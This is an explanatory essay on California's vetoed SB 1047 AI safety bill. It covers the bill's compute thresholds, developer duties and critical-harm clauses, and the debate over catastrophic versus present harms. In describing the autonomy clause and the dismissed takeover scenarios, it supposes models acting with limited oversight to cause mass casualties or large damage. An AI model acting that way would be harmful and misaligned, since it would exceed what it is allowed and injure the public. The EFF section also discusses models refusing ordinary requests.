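# Catastrophic harms versus present harms in the debate over California's SB 1047

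## What SB 1047 required and which harms it covered

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, wanted companies that train the largest of these models to take precautions against a short list of disasters, mainly attacks with biological and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and serious crimes by AI systems acting on their own. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

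Opponents raised many objections to the bill, including its effects on innovation and open-source AI. Some argued that it addressed disasters that had not happened and left out harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). Supporters replied that a law against a catastrophe is useful only if it passes before the catastrophe happens. Both arguments depend on what the bill covered, and public descriptions of it were often wrong. *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (Brookings, 2024) found that opponents misdescribed even which developers had to comply.

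### Who had to comply

The bill's duties applied to developers of a "covered model". Under the enrolled text sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a new model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, in Communications of the ACM, gave these conditions as alternatives, which makes the bill look broader than it was. As computing gets cheaper, training a model with more than 10^26 operations could eventually cost less than $100 million, and such a model would not be covered. Brookings explained that legislators added the price condition to keep falling computing prices from bringing smaller companies under the law.

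A company could also become a covered developer by fine-tuning an existing covered model, or training it further on new data, if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the computing thresholds each year, but it could not change the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation. A startup that built a product on another company's model had none of these developer duties unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

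In June 2024, no known model qualified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the required computing power.

### What developers owed

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities and under what conditions it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer also had to put senior people in charge of compliance and publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The state's Attorney General could ask for the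 full version.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it addressed. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. After release, the developer had to conduct annual reviews, sign a yearly statement of compliance and, from 2026, undergo a yearly independent audit. It also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

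"Reasonable care" is a standard from negligence law. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organizations. Earlier drafts of the bill had called for "reasonable assurance", a less established phrase that Brookings thought was probably stricter. Courts were to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A disaster involving a model therefore did not by itself prove that its developer had broken the law.

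The shutdown duty caused more alarm than its final wording warranted. It applied to training runs and to models "controlled by" the developer, but not to copies of an open model that other people had downloaded. An earlier draft had left this unclear, and the last amendments settled it.

Under the bill, developers also could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about violations, or punish them for doing so. This protection extended to reports about smaller models that the rest of the bill did not cover, if an employee of a covered developer had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill separately required companies running large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

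The Attorney General could sue for violations. Civil penalties against a developer for unsafe practice could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation had caused death, injury, property harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled text applied this condition to the penalties and listed injunctions (court orders to stop or do something) separately. Brookings read the bill more strictly, as barring the state from suing at all until harm had occurred or was imminent. The difference may have been small in practice because, as Calvin pointed out, California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

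### The definition of critical harm

The testing, the safeguards and the ban on release all depended on the definition of critical harm. Such a harm had to be "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model or a derivative of one, such as a copy or modified version, and fall under one of four clauses.

- The weapons clause covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties. The legislature left "mass casualties" undefined, and this clause had no dollar alternative. A radiological device that made a city centre unusable for years but killed nobody would not have met it.
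- The cyberattack clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. The June draft had lacked that condition, so the final wording was narrower.
- The autonomy clause covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight. The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It also had to be something that would count, if a human did it, as a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. This phrasing spared a court from having to decide whether software can intend anything.
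- The residual clause covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity". A court would have had to work out its limits, and the radiological device might have come in here.

The definition also had exclusions, and legislators repeatedly rewrote the most important one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the spring version, which counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The Assembly committee considered this test flawed because the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that anyone can pick up a knife. It replaced the test with an exclusion for harms from publicly accessible information, which it admitted was also imperfect.

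The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. The exclusion is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as a search engine. Calvin described the case the new wording was meant to cover, in which a model does the expert work of combining obscure virology papers into a usable bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person could not assemble them, so the harm would count.

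Two further exclusions dealt with causation. The first excluded harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The second excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The original developer was not responsible if a criminal modified its model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch.

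### Three invented cases

Suppose an attacker uses a covered model to break into the control systems of California's power grid, and the outage does $600 million in damage without killing anyone. The grid is critical infrastructure under the bill because losing it would have a debilitating effect on the state's economy and public safety, and the damage exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold. The attack counts as a critical harm if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions that an ordinary person could not have found elsewhere. If the model only explained in general terms how substations work, the cyberattack clause does not apply.

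Even in the clear version, the developer would not automatically be liable. The Attorney General would have to show that the company had committed a violation, such as skipping its own tests. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed $10 million, a sixtieth of the damage, although the state could also seek damages. If the attacker had used a model below the computing threshold, the developer duties would not have applied, however large the loss.

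SB 1047 did not cover a hiring tool that marks down 10,000 applicants because of their race. Such a tool involves no weapon and no attack on infrastructure. It may well act with little human supervision, but rejected applicants are not casualties. Even if each applicant lost $50,000 in wages, for a total of $500 million, the autonomy clause would not apply, because employment discrimination in California is ordinarily a civil wrong, not a crime under the Penal Code. The residual clause is a poor fit too, since it concerns public safety and security. The bill left other law standing, so the applicants would have kept any claims they had under discrimination law.

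The last case is a sexual deepfake of a private person. The injury may be severe and lasting, but it affects one person, and no clause covers it. The tool would probably have been out of scope too, because no model known in mid-2024 was large enough to be covered. California dealt with this harm in other bills. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that the legislature sent to Newsom that session, and the eight he had already signed included rules on deepfake nudes.

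So a company could have complied with SB 1047 if it tested a covered model thoroughly for help with weapons and cyberattacks but never checked whether the model ranked job applicants fairly. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office conceded in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that it "won’t address all of AI’s risks and harms".

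### Present, catastrophic and existential harm

The hiring tool and the deepfake are examples of present harms, which AI systems are said to cause already. The grid attack is a catastrophic harm, meaning one on the scale of the bill's critical harms. Existential risk is the much larger risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A harm can be both present and catastrophic, as a $600 million grid attack would be once it had happened, because "present" refers to time and "catastrophic" to size.

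The debate often conflated catastrophic and existential harm, and the bill's supporters contributed to this. The enrolled text does not mention extinction, but the Assembly committee opened its analysis with an open letter in which current and former AI company employees listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The committee then presented the bill as a framework for oversight in response to the risk of extinction. On the opposing side, *Communications of the ACM* dismissed as implausible the fear of a machine takeover like that of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and concluded that AI law should not rest on "conjecture". This objection has some bearing on the autonomy clause but very little on the danger of a person using a model to help make a pathogen. Someone can think extinction is far-fetched and still want a rule against that use.

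The two sides also disputed the labels "hypothetical" and "speculative". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected that the bill addressed "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks" (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024). She was right if "hypothetical" means that the event has not yet happened, and supporters hardly denied it. The Assembly committee wrote of models "not yet known to exist", and called it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, could cause a critical harm.

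Calling the harms "speculative" is a stronger claim, that there is no good reason to expect them, and supporters disagreed with it. As early as 2023, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* of "early signs" that future models could make large-scale harm easier to cause. Anthropic, an AI developer the bill would have regulated, went further and said, based on work with biodefense and cyber experts, that serious misuse might come "in as little as 1-3 years" (quoted in Kohler). This was one company's forecast, and outsiders could not easily check it, but it was more than a guess because it drew on evidence about what models can do. The two sides disagreed partly about whether only harm that has already happened counts as evidence, or whether tests showing that a system could cause harm count too.

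### Timeline

- September 2023: Wiener published an outline, SB 294, which stated aims without full legal text. TIME quoted its concern with "catastrophic unintended consequences" of future models.
- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047. The Senate passed it on 21 May, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
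- 15 August 2024: Wiener announced major amendments. They changed the legal standard for developers, removed a perjury penalty and dropped plans for a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passed the amended bill, and the Senate gave its final approval a day later.
- 9 September 2024: the bill reached the governor's desk, by the record in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).
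- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things to its use of a model's size as the measure of its danger.

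## The objection that the bill regulated hypothetical harms and left out documented ones

Members of Congress made the best-known version of this objection. On 7 August 2024, Lofgren wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored risks that were already demonstrable, including misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and workforce displacement (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

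On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House, Lofgren among them, asked Newsom to veto the bill. They expected "very little public safety benefit" from it, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report. An Assembly committee amended the bill the same day, but the changes did not win them over. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, that the bill still put "speculative misuse" ahead of misuse that people could already demonstrate, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. (Anna Eshoo was a Democrat from Palo Alto and had also signed the letter to Newsom.)

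The wording changed over those twelve days. Lofgren first wrote only about existential risks. The letter to Newsom added "extreme misuse scenarios", as the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig quoted it in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). By 19 August, the sentence making this objection no longer mentioned existential risk. That version is the strongest, because the bill was mostly about people misusing models.

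Lofgren also doubted that companies could do what the bill required. Researchers had no standardized tests that would let a developer confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm, and she thought it premature to base legal duties on such tests. She wrote that developers had to adhere to outside guidance, when the bill only required them to consider it. Her general point about the immature science was fair, but it also weakens her case, because without reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, confirmed findings of danger will be rare whether or not the danger is real.

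Two computer scientists made related arguments in the press. In Fortune's *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (2024), Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote that the bill "does not address the potential harms of AI advancement, including bias and deepfakes" and instead set an arbitrary threshold of computing power and cost. She said this alarmed her most, although most of the article was about open-source software and university research. Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain, objected to regulating models at all. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he urged Newsom not to act on fears of "hypothetical harms" and asked lawmakers to regulate harmful applications of AI.

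### Four separate claims

The critics usually ran several claims together:

- There was little evidence that advanced models cause catastrophic harm.
- The bill ignored harms that were already demonstrable.
- The bill would therefore do little to protect Californians.
- Lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and leave the models alone.

Whether the bill left out documented harms is a separate question from whether the harms it regulated were hypothetical. The bill did leave out most present harms, as the cases of the hiring tool and the sexual deepfake showed, and its supporters admitted this. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, told the members of Congress that they were right to say it did not address deepfakes and misinformation. But this omission has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. Adding a chapter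 on hiring discrimination to SB 1047 would have covered a present harm without changing the evidence about weapons. Li, in her article, complained about the missing harms without discussing the evidence on weapons or cyberattacks.

Both sides also partly agreed that the evidence was thin. A coalition of business and policy groups wrote to Newsom that there were no real-world cases of people using foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) to cause mass casualties. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) therefore called the harms "entirely theoretical". The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stated that the capabilities at issue were ones that "models currently do not possess", though it added that models trained in the next couple of years might have them.

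The bill could have protected people even though the evidence for catastrophic harms was thin and the bill left out documented ones. How much it would have protected them depends on how likely a catastrophe was, how much damage it would do and how much the bill would have reduced the chance of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-assisted attack would do $10 billion in damage and that the bill would have cut the chance of one by a tenth. If the yearly chance without the bill was one in 1,000, the bill would have prevented $1 million in expected damage a year. If it was one in 50, the bill would have prevented $20 million. Thin evidence makes it hard to choose between these estimates, but it does not show that the lower one is right.

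The bill might also have failed to protect people even if the danger was real. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that a California law could not stop someone in another state from releasing a modified open model that Californians could then download. They concluded that the bill would barely hinder anyone trying to build a weapon. This argument is stronger than the objection that the bill left out documented harms, because it concerns what the bill was meant to do.

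### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought regulating the blender made more sense than regulating the motor, since the motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it. In his view, the safety of a general-purpose technology depends much more on how people use it than on the technology itself. He gave two examples of the approach he preferred: a US Senate bill on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and federal action against AI-generated product reviews.

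Regulating how AI is used works well for many present harms. A regulator can require an employer to check its hiring software, whichever model the software runs on, and the employer has good reason to comply. This approach works less well against someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and a further rule against using AI to do it would probably not deter someone willing to commit that crime. The coalition said in its letter to Newsom that laws holding bad actors directly responsible could deal with any misuse, but punishment after the event is a poor remedy for mass casualties.

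Ng's comparison also assumes that a model gives an attacker no more help than a motor gives a bomb-maker. Anyone can buy a motor, and a bomb-maker who can't get one from one manufacturer can go to another. A model that could guide an untrained person through the hard steps of making a pathogen would be much harder to replace. The comparison therefore fits models that add little to what people can already do, but the dispute was about whether future models would add more. SB 1047 also required only reasonable care, not the guarantee that Ng called impossible.

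A better version of the argument is that the danger is real but could be stopped somewhere other than the model. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such controls could work whether the attacker used a chatbot, a textbook or neither. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, likewise advised policymakers that some measures work better at "choke points" downstream of the model. But a cyberattack on a power grid needs no rare materials, so there is no equivalent physical choke point. Controls on weapons materials also do not rule out model testing.

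### Marginal risk and the paper Lofgren cited

The only source Lofgren gave for her statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by 25 researchers (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Open models are those whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are widely available to download. The developer cannot recall an open model or monitor how people use it.

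The paper examines the marginal risk of open models compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. Some earlier research had left out this comparison. An article about the paper, written by the same team for Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described one MIT study as "a cautionary tale" because it had done so.

Their method has six steps. They worked through it for sexual deepfakes, among other cases:

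1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here, individuals or online groups make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and an older bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. Look at existing defenses. Social media platforms can take images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them.
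4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, which made the job much easier for non-experts, and there were documented victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, although platforms can still remove the images and the specially tailored models.
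6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Safeguards on future models, for example, would do nothing about those already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case, but they judged the marginal risk to be low for software that automatically searches for security flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this purpose, attackers already had such tools, and defenders could use them too. In judging the risk to be low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

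The paper also applied its six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study on biological weapons assessed neither the existing risk nor the risk that open models added to it. The paper cited two newer studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. It also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle.

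This gives Lofgren's sentence some support. As of February 2024, published research had not shown that open models made mass-casualty attacks more likely, and the paper contrasts this with clear harm from deepfakes. But the support is weaker than her footnote suggests.

The paper is about open models, while SB 1047 covered both open and closed ones. The difference matters because the paper sometimes compares open models with closed ones. If a closed model and an open model can both guide a novice through making a pathogen, the open one may add little risk by comparison, but both are dangerous. The bill avoided this problem because its exclusion for accessible information compared a model with sources other than covered models.

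The paper also described the research as "insufficient" to measure marginal risk, which does not mean that the risk is low. It cautioned that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself prove an increase in risk. Its method did not account for dangers nobody had yet thought of, and it predicted that marginal risk would change as models improved. SB 1047 was written for models more powerful than any the paper could have examined.

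Finally, the paper sets aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, calling them speculative. It therefore gives no evidence for or against the existential risks that Lofgren mentioned in the sentence before her footnote, and little evidence about the bill's clause on models acting with limited human oversight.

The five harms on Lofgren's list are not equally well documented, and the same standard of marginal risk casts doubt on one of them, misinformation. She wrote that there was "ample evidence" of harm from discrimination and misinformation but gave no source. The disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues assessed was also incomplete and lacked evidence of marginal risk. People spread falsehoods long before language models existed, so a critic who asks what AI adds to the risk of bioterrorism should also ask what it adds to misinformation.

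Lofgren also cited a federal report by the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. She summarized its advice as leaving open models unrestricted for now and monitoring them for risks. The NTIA also wrote that quantifying marginal risk was "extremely difficult" and wanted indicators that could give early warning, including assessments of what leading closed models could do. SB 1047 would have made developers test such models and keep records. Although Lofgren and Eshoo opposed the bill, they welcomed its public reporting rules as a way to learn about the "true risks" of frontier systems.

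### The replies from Wiener and Lessig

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren within four days in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, denying that existential risk was the bill's focus, whatever one thought of "Terminator" scenarios. He said the bill addressed severe but tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. The bill's definition of critical harm supports his account, but Lofgren's mistake was understandable because the Assembly committee had itself presented the bill as a response to extinction risk.

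He also argued that the evidence was better than Lofgren allowed. He cited press reports that national security experts saw models approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, and a prediction by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. OpenAI, Anthropic and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, had all listed biological weapons as a concern. Most of this was expert judgment about where models were heading, not published measurement. It is enough to answer the charge that the danger was purely imaginary, but it does not refute Lofgren's narrower statement that there was little scientific evidence of actual harm.

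On the harms that the bill left out, Wiener said that California usually considers proposals one at a time, whereas Congress often combines them in a large package. He had similarly told Fortune in July that "You can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). His letter to Lofgren listed nine other AI bills from the session, which roughly match her five harms as follows.

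| Harm on Lofgren's list | Bills on Wiener's list |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | AB 2355 (disclosure in AI-generated political ads), AB 2655 (platforms to block or label deceptive election content), AB 2839 (limits on altered media in campaign material), AB 3211 (disclosure of synthetic content), SB 942 (tools to detect AI-generated content) |
| Discrimination | AB 2930 (impact assessments for automated decision tools) |
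| Nonconsensual deepfakes | AB 1836 (digital replicas of dead people), AB 1856 (sexual deepfakes), SB 933 (AI-generated child sexual abuse images) |
| Environmental impacts | None |
| Workforce displacement | None |

The list shows that California's legislators were considering bills on present harms, though SB 1047 did not address them. Coverage was uneven, with five bills on misinformation and only one on discrimination. Wiener claimed only that the bills covered discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, so the two empty rows do not contradict him, but they leave part of Lofgren's complaint unanswered. He added that about 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature and offered to send her the rest. All nine listed bills were still pending, so none of them protected anyone yet.

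Lessig had co-signed *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which supported SB 1047. He agreed that the bill left out many risks and that California and Congress should address them. But he compared the critics' objection to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. If the wildfire bill is good, he argued, legislators should pass it and write another one for floods.

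This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks the missing harms are reason enough to reject the bill. It would fail only if passing one bill made the other less likely to pass, for example by using up legislators' time or the public's attention. Neither Lessig nor Lofgren offered evidence on whether that would happen.

The wildfire comparison is a weaker answer to the claim that the evidence was thin. California has wildfires every year, and they clearly destroy homes, but a critic could say that SB 1047 targeted a kind of disaster the state had never seen. Lessig answered this separately by asking whether the lack of mass casualties from bioengineering would be a reason not to regulate it. It would not, because a government can have good grounds to expect a harm before it occurs. But this shows only that a lack of past casualties does not rule out regulation, and someone still has to give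 positive grounds for expecting the harm.

Lessig went too far when he suggested that only people certain the risks would never materialize had reason to reject the bill. An opponent could think the risk was real but too small to justify the bill's burdens, or prefer a different remedy. His wildfire comparison also doesn't show whether SB 1047 was a good way to reduce the risk. That depends on how the bill would affect open-source developers, how likely it was to stop an attacker, and what the alternatives were, all of which critics had raised.

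Wiener wrote in his letter that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it built its models, so a large developer could not escape them by moving. This answers much of the concern about models from other states, but a developer with no business in California could still put a model online. He and Gandhi both responded to calls for federal rules by pointing out that Congress had failed to pass any. Federal controls on weapons materials may well be the better policy, but California could not rely on controls that Congress had not enacted.

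### Financial interests on both sides

Many of the bill's opponents had money at stake. They included large technology companies and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment in AI. Ng ran an investment fund and chaired an AI company, according to his biography in TIME. Business groups also took up the argument about present harms. Two days after Lofgren's letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) complained in very similar terms that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and workforce displacement. Wiener said that several of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on those harms. That would be a fair reason to doubt those companies' sincerity, but not every critic's. Ng, for example, told Goldman that he would love to see rules against deepfake pornography.

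The bill's supporters also had backers. Goldman reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated action fund sponsored the bill, received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism. Many people in this philanthropic movement prioritize existential risk from AI. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Ng accused unnamed makers of closed models of lobbying for regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors.

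None of this settles the argument, because the main claims can be checked without trusting the people who made them. Anyone can read the bill and see that it has no clause on hiring discrimination, whether a chamber of commerce or a civil rights group points it out. Readers can also see that Lessig answers only one of the claims with his wildfire comparison. Interests matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word for something, so an investor's warning that developers will leave California deserves some suspicion, as does an AI company's account of how dangerous its next model will be.

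## What AI ethics researchers held against the focus on catastrophe

AI ethics researchers, who study how AI systems affect people, especially those with little power, objected to the focus on catastrophe before SB 1047 existed. They also went further than the bill's opponents in Congress and business, such as Lofgren and Li, who complained that it left out certain harms. The researchers asked who gets to decide which harms count and who gains from that decision.

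### The reply to the call for a pause

In March 2023, almost a year before Wiener introduced his bill, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on existential risk. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later supported SB 1047.

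The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title refers to their description of a language model as a system that strings words together by probability, without any grasp of meaning. The four did not welcome the citation, and replied on 31 March on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded.

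Their first complaint was that the letter's signatories worried about imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored the harm companies were already doing. The critics listed worker exploitation and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and a concentration of power that worsens inequality. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

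They also thought that warnings of catastrophe help developers advertise, because describing a chatbot as a mind that might outwit humanity makes it sound very powerful. Readers may then trust its answers too much and blame the machine for what its makers did. The four wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They considered it dangerous to "distract ourselves" with visions of utopia or apocalypse. This is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to catastrophic or existential risk reduces attention to present harms, but they offered no measurements to support it.

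Finally, the four argued that the people AI harms most should take part in decisions about it. Their examples were immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies take, gig workers, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs. The four did not want to leave these decisions to technology executives, or to academics who largely depend on Silicon Valley for money.

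Parts of the reply overstate the case. The four wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but it included questions about whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and whether to automate away all jobs. It also recommended watermarks for synthetic media, a recommendation the four endorsed.

The argument about flattery also holds only if the warnings are exaggerated. If a model can help someone break into a power grid, saying so isn't hype, and the company that built it is no less accountable. People with little say are exposed to catastrophes too. Gig workers and immigrants would have no say in whether an engineered pathogen spread, and they would probably be among the worst hit.

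The argument about power is harder to answer because it applies even if every warning of catastrophe is accurate. Someone still has to decide which dangers to legislate against first. SB 1047 covered damage from a large grid outage but not an equal amount in wages lost to discriminatory hiring software. There may be good reasons for that choice, but job applicants had little part in it.

### The TESCREAL argument

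Gebru took the question of motives further with the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* page lists:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.
- Extropianism is an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that runaway machine intelligence will transform civilization.
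- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to humanity's descendants merging with machines and spreading through space.
- Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI.
- Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement whose donors also funded one of the groups behind SB 1047.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present.

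Gebru and Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, argued that the TESCREAL ideologies motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any intellectual task. They traced these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argued that its racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They wrote that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". Their claim is about the ideologies, and the nonprofit Globaia cautions in its notes on the paper that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas, and that adherents do not all hold every view in the bundle.

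The history of these ideas may explain why wealthy donors and AI companies talk about extinction more than about hiring software, but it can't show whether the danger is real. Whether models will help people make pathogens doesn't depend on anyone's views about colonizing space, and biosecurity experts can test that prediction without knowing about cosmism.

The charge that companies talk about safety to escape accountability fits a voluntary pledge, which a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient, but it fits SB 1047 less well. The bill would have let the Attorney General sue companies that failed to take the precautions many of them said they were already taking. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliate sponsored the bill, said in remarks that Goldman reported that most companies were already testing their models under a federal executive order, and that the bill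 turned this into a law that a later president could not rescind. Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) names Meta, OpenAI and Google among the opponents. Their opposition suggests that a legal duty to prevent catastrophe serves developers less well than talking about catastrophe does.

Gebru and Torres urged researchers to work on defined tasks "for which we can develop safety protocols" and not to build all-knowing systems. This went well beyond Wiener's bill, which allowed companies to build such systems but held them responsible for testing them with reasonable care. Lofgren had started from a similar doubt about testing but concluded that it was too early to put duties on developers.

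The 2023 reply predates SB 1047, and the TESCREAL paper is about the ideas behind AGI, so neither shows what Bender, Gebru or Mitchell thought of Wiener's bill. Someone who fully agreed with both texts could have supported the bill because it would regulate large companies, or opposed it because it would protect people against the wrong harms.

### What digital-rights and open-source groups said about the bill

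The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, did address the bill itself, and it did so early. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March 2024, EFF (2024) took the position "support if amended". It wrote that the focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". This is the distraction hypothesis again, in one sentence and without evidence. Most of the letter was about other things:

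- EFF found key terms too vague. It asked who would decide which threats were "of comparable severity" to the listed ones, and by what measure.
- It objected to criminal penalties for developers who had declared a model safe and turned out to be wrong.
- It worried about privacy, because companies running computing clusters would have to identify certain customers, keep records for seven years and hand them to the state on request.
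- It feared that unclear shutdown powers would give the government control over models that people were using lawfully.

EFF called risk assessment good practice that "should be standard", but it doubted whether a developer could make a general-purpose model safe. It borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A language model can write a convincing phishing email, but the email itself is an ordinary message asking someone to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to. A model that refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor were not writing about SB 1047; EFF applied their argument to the bill.

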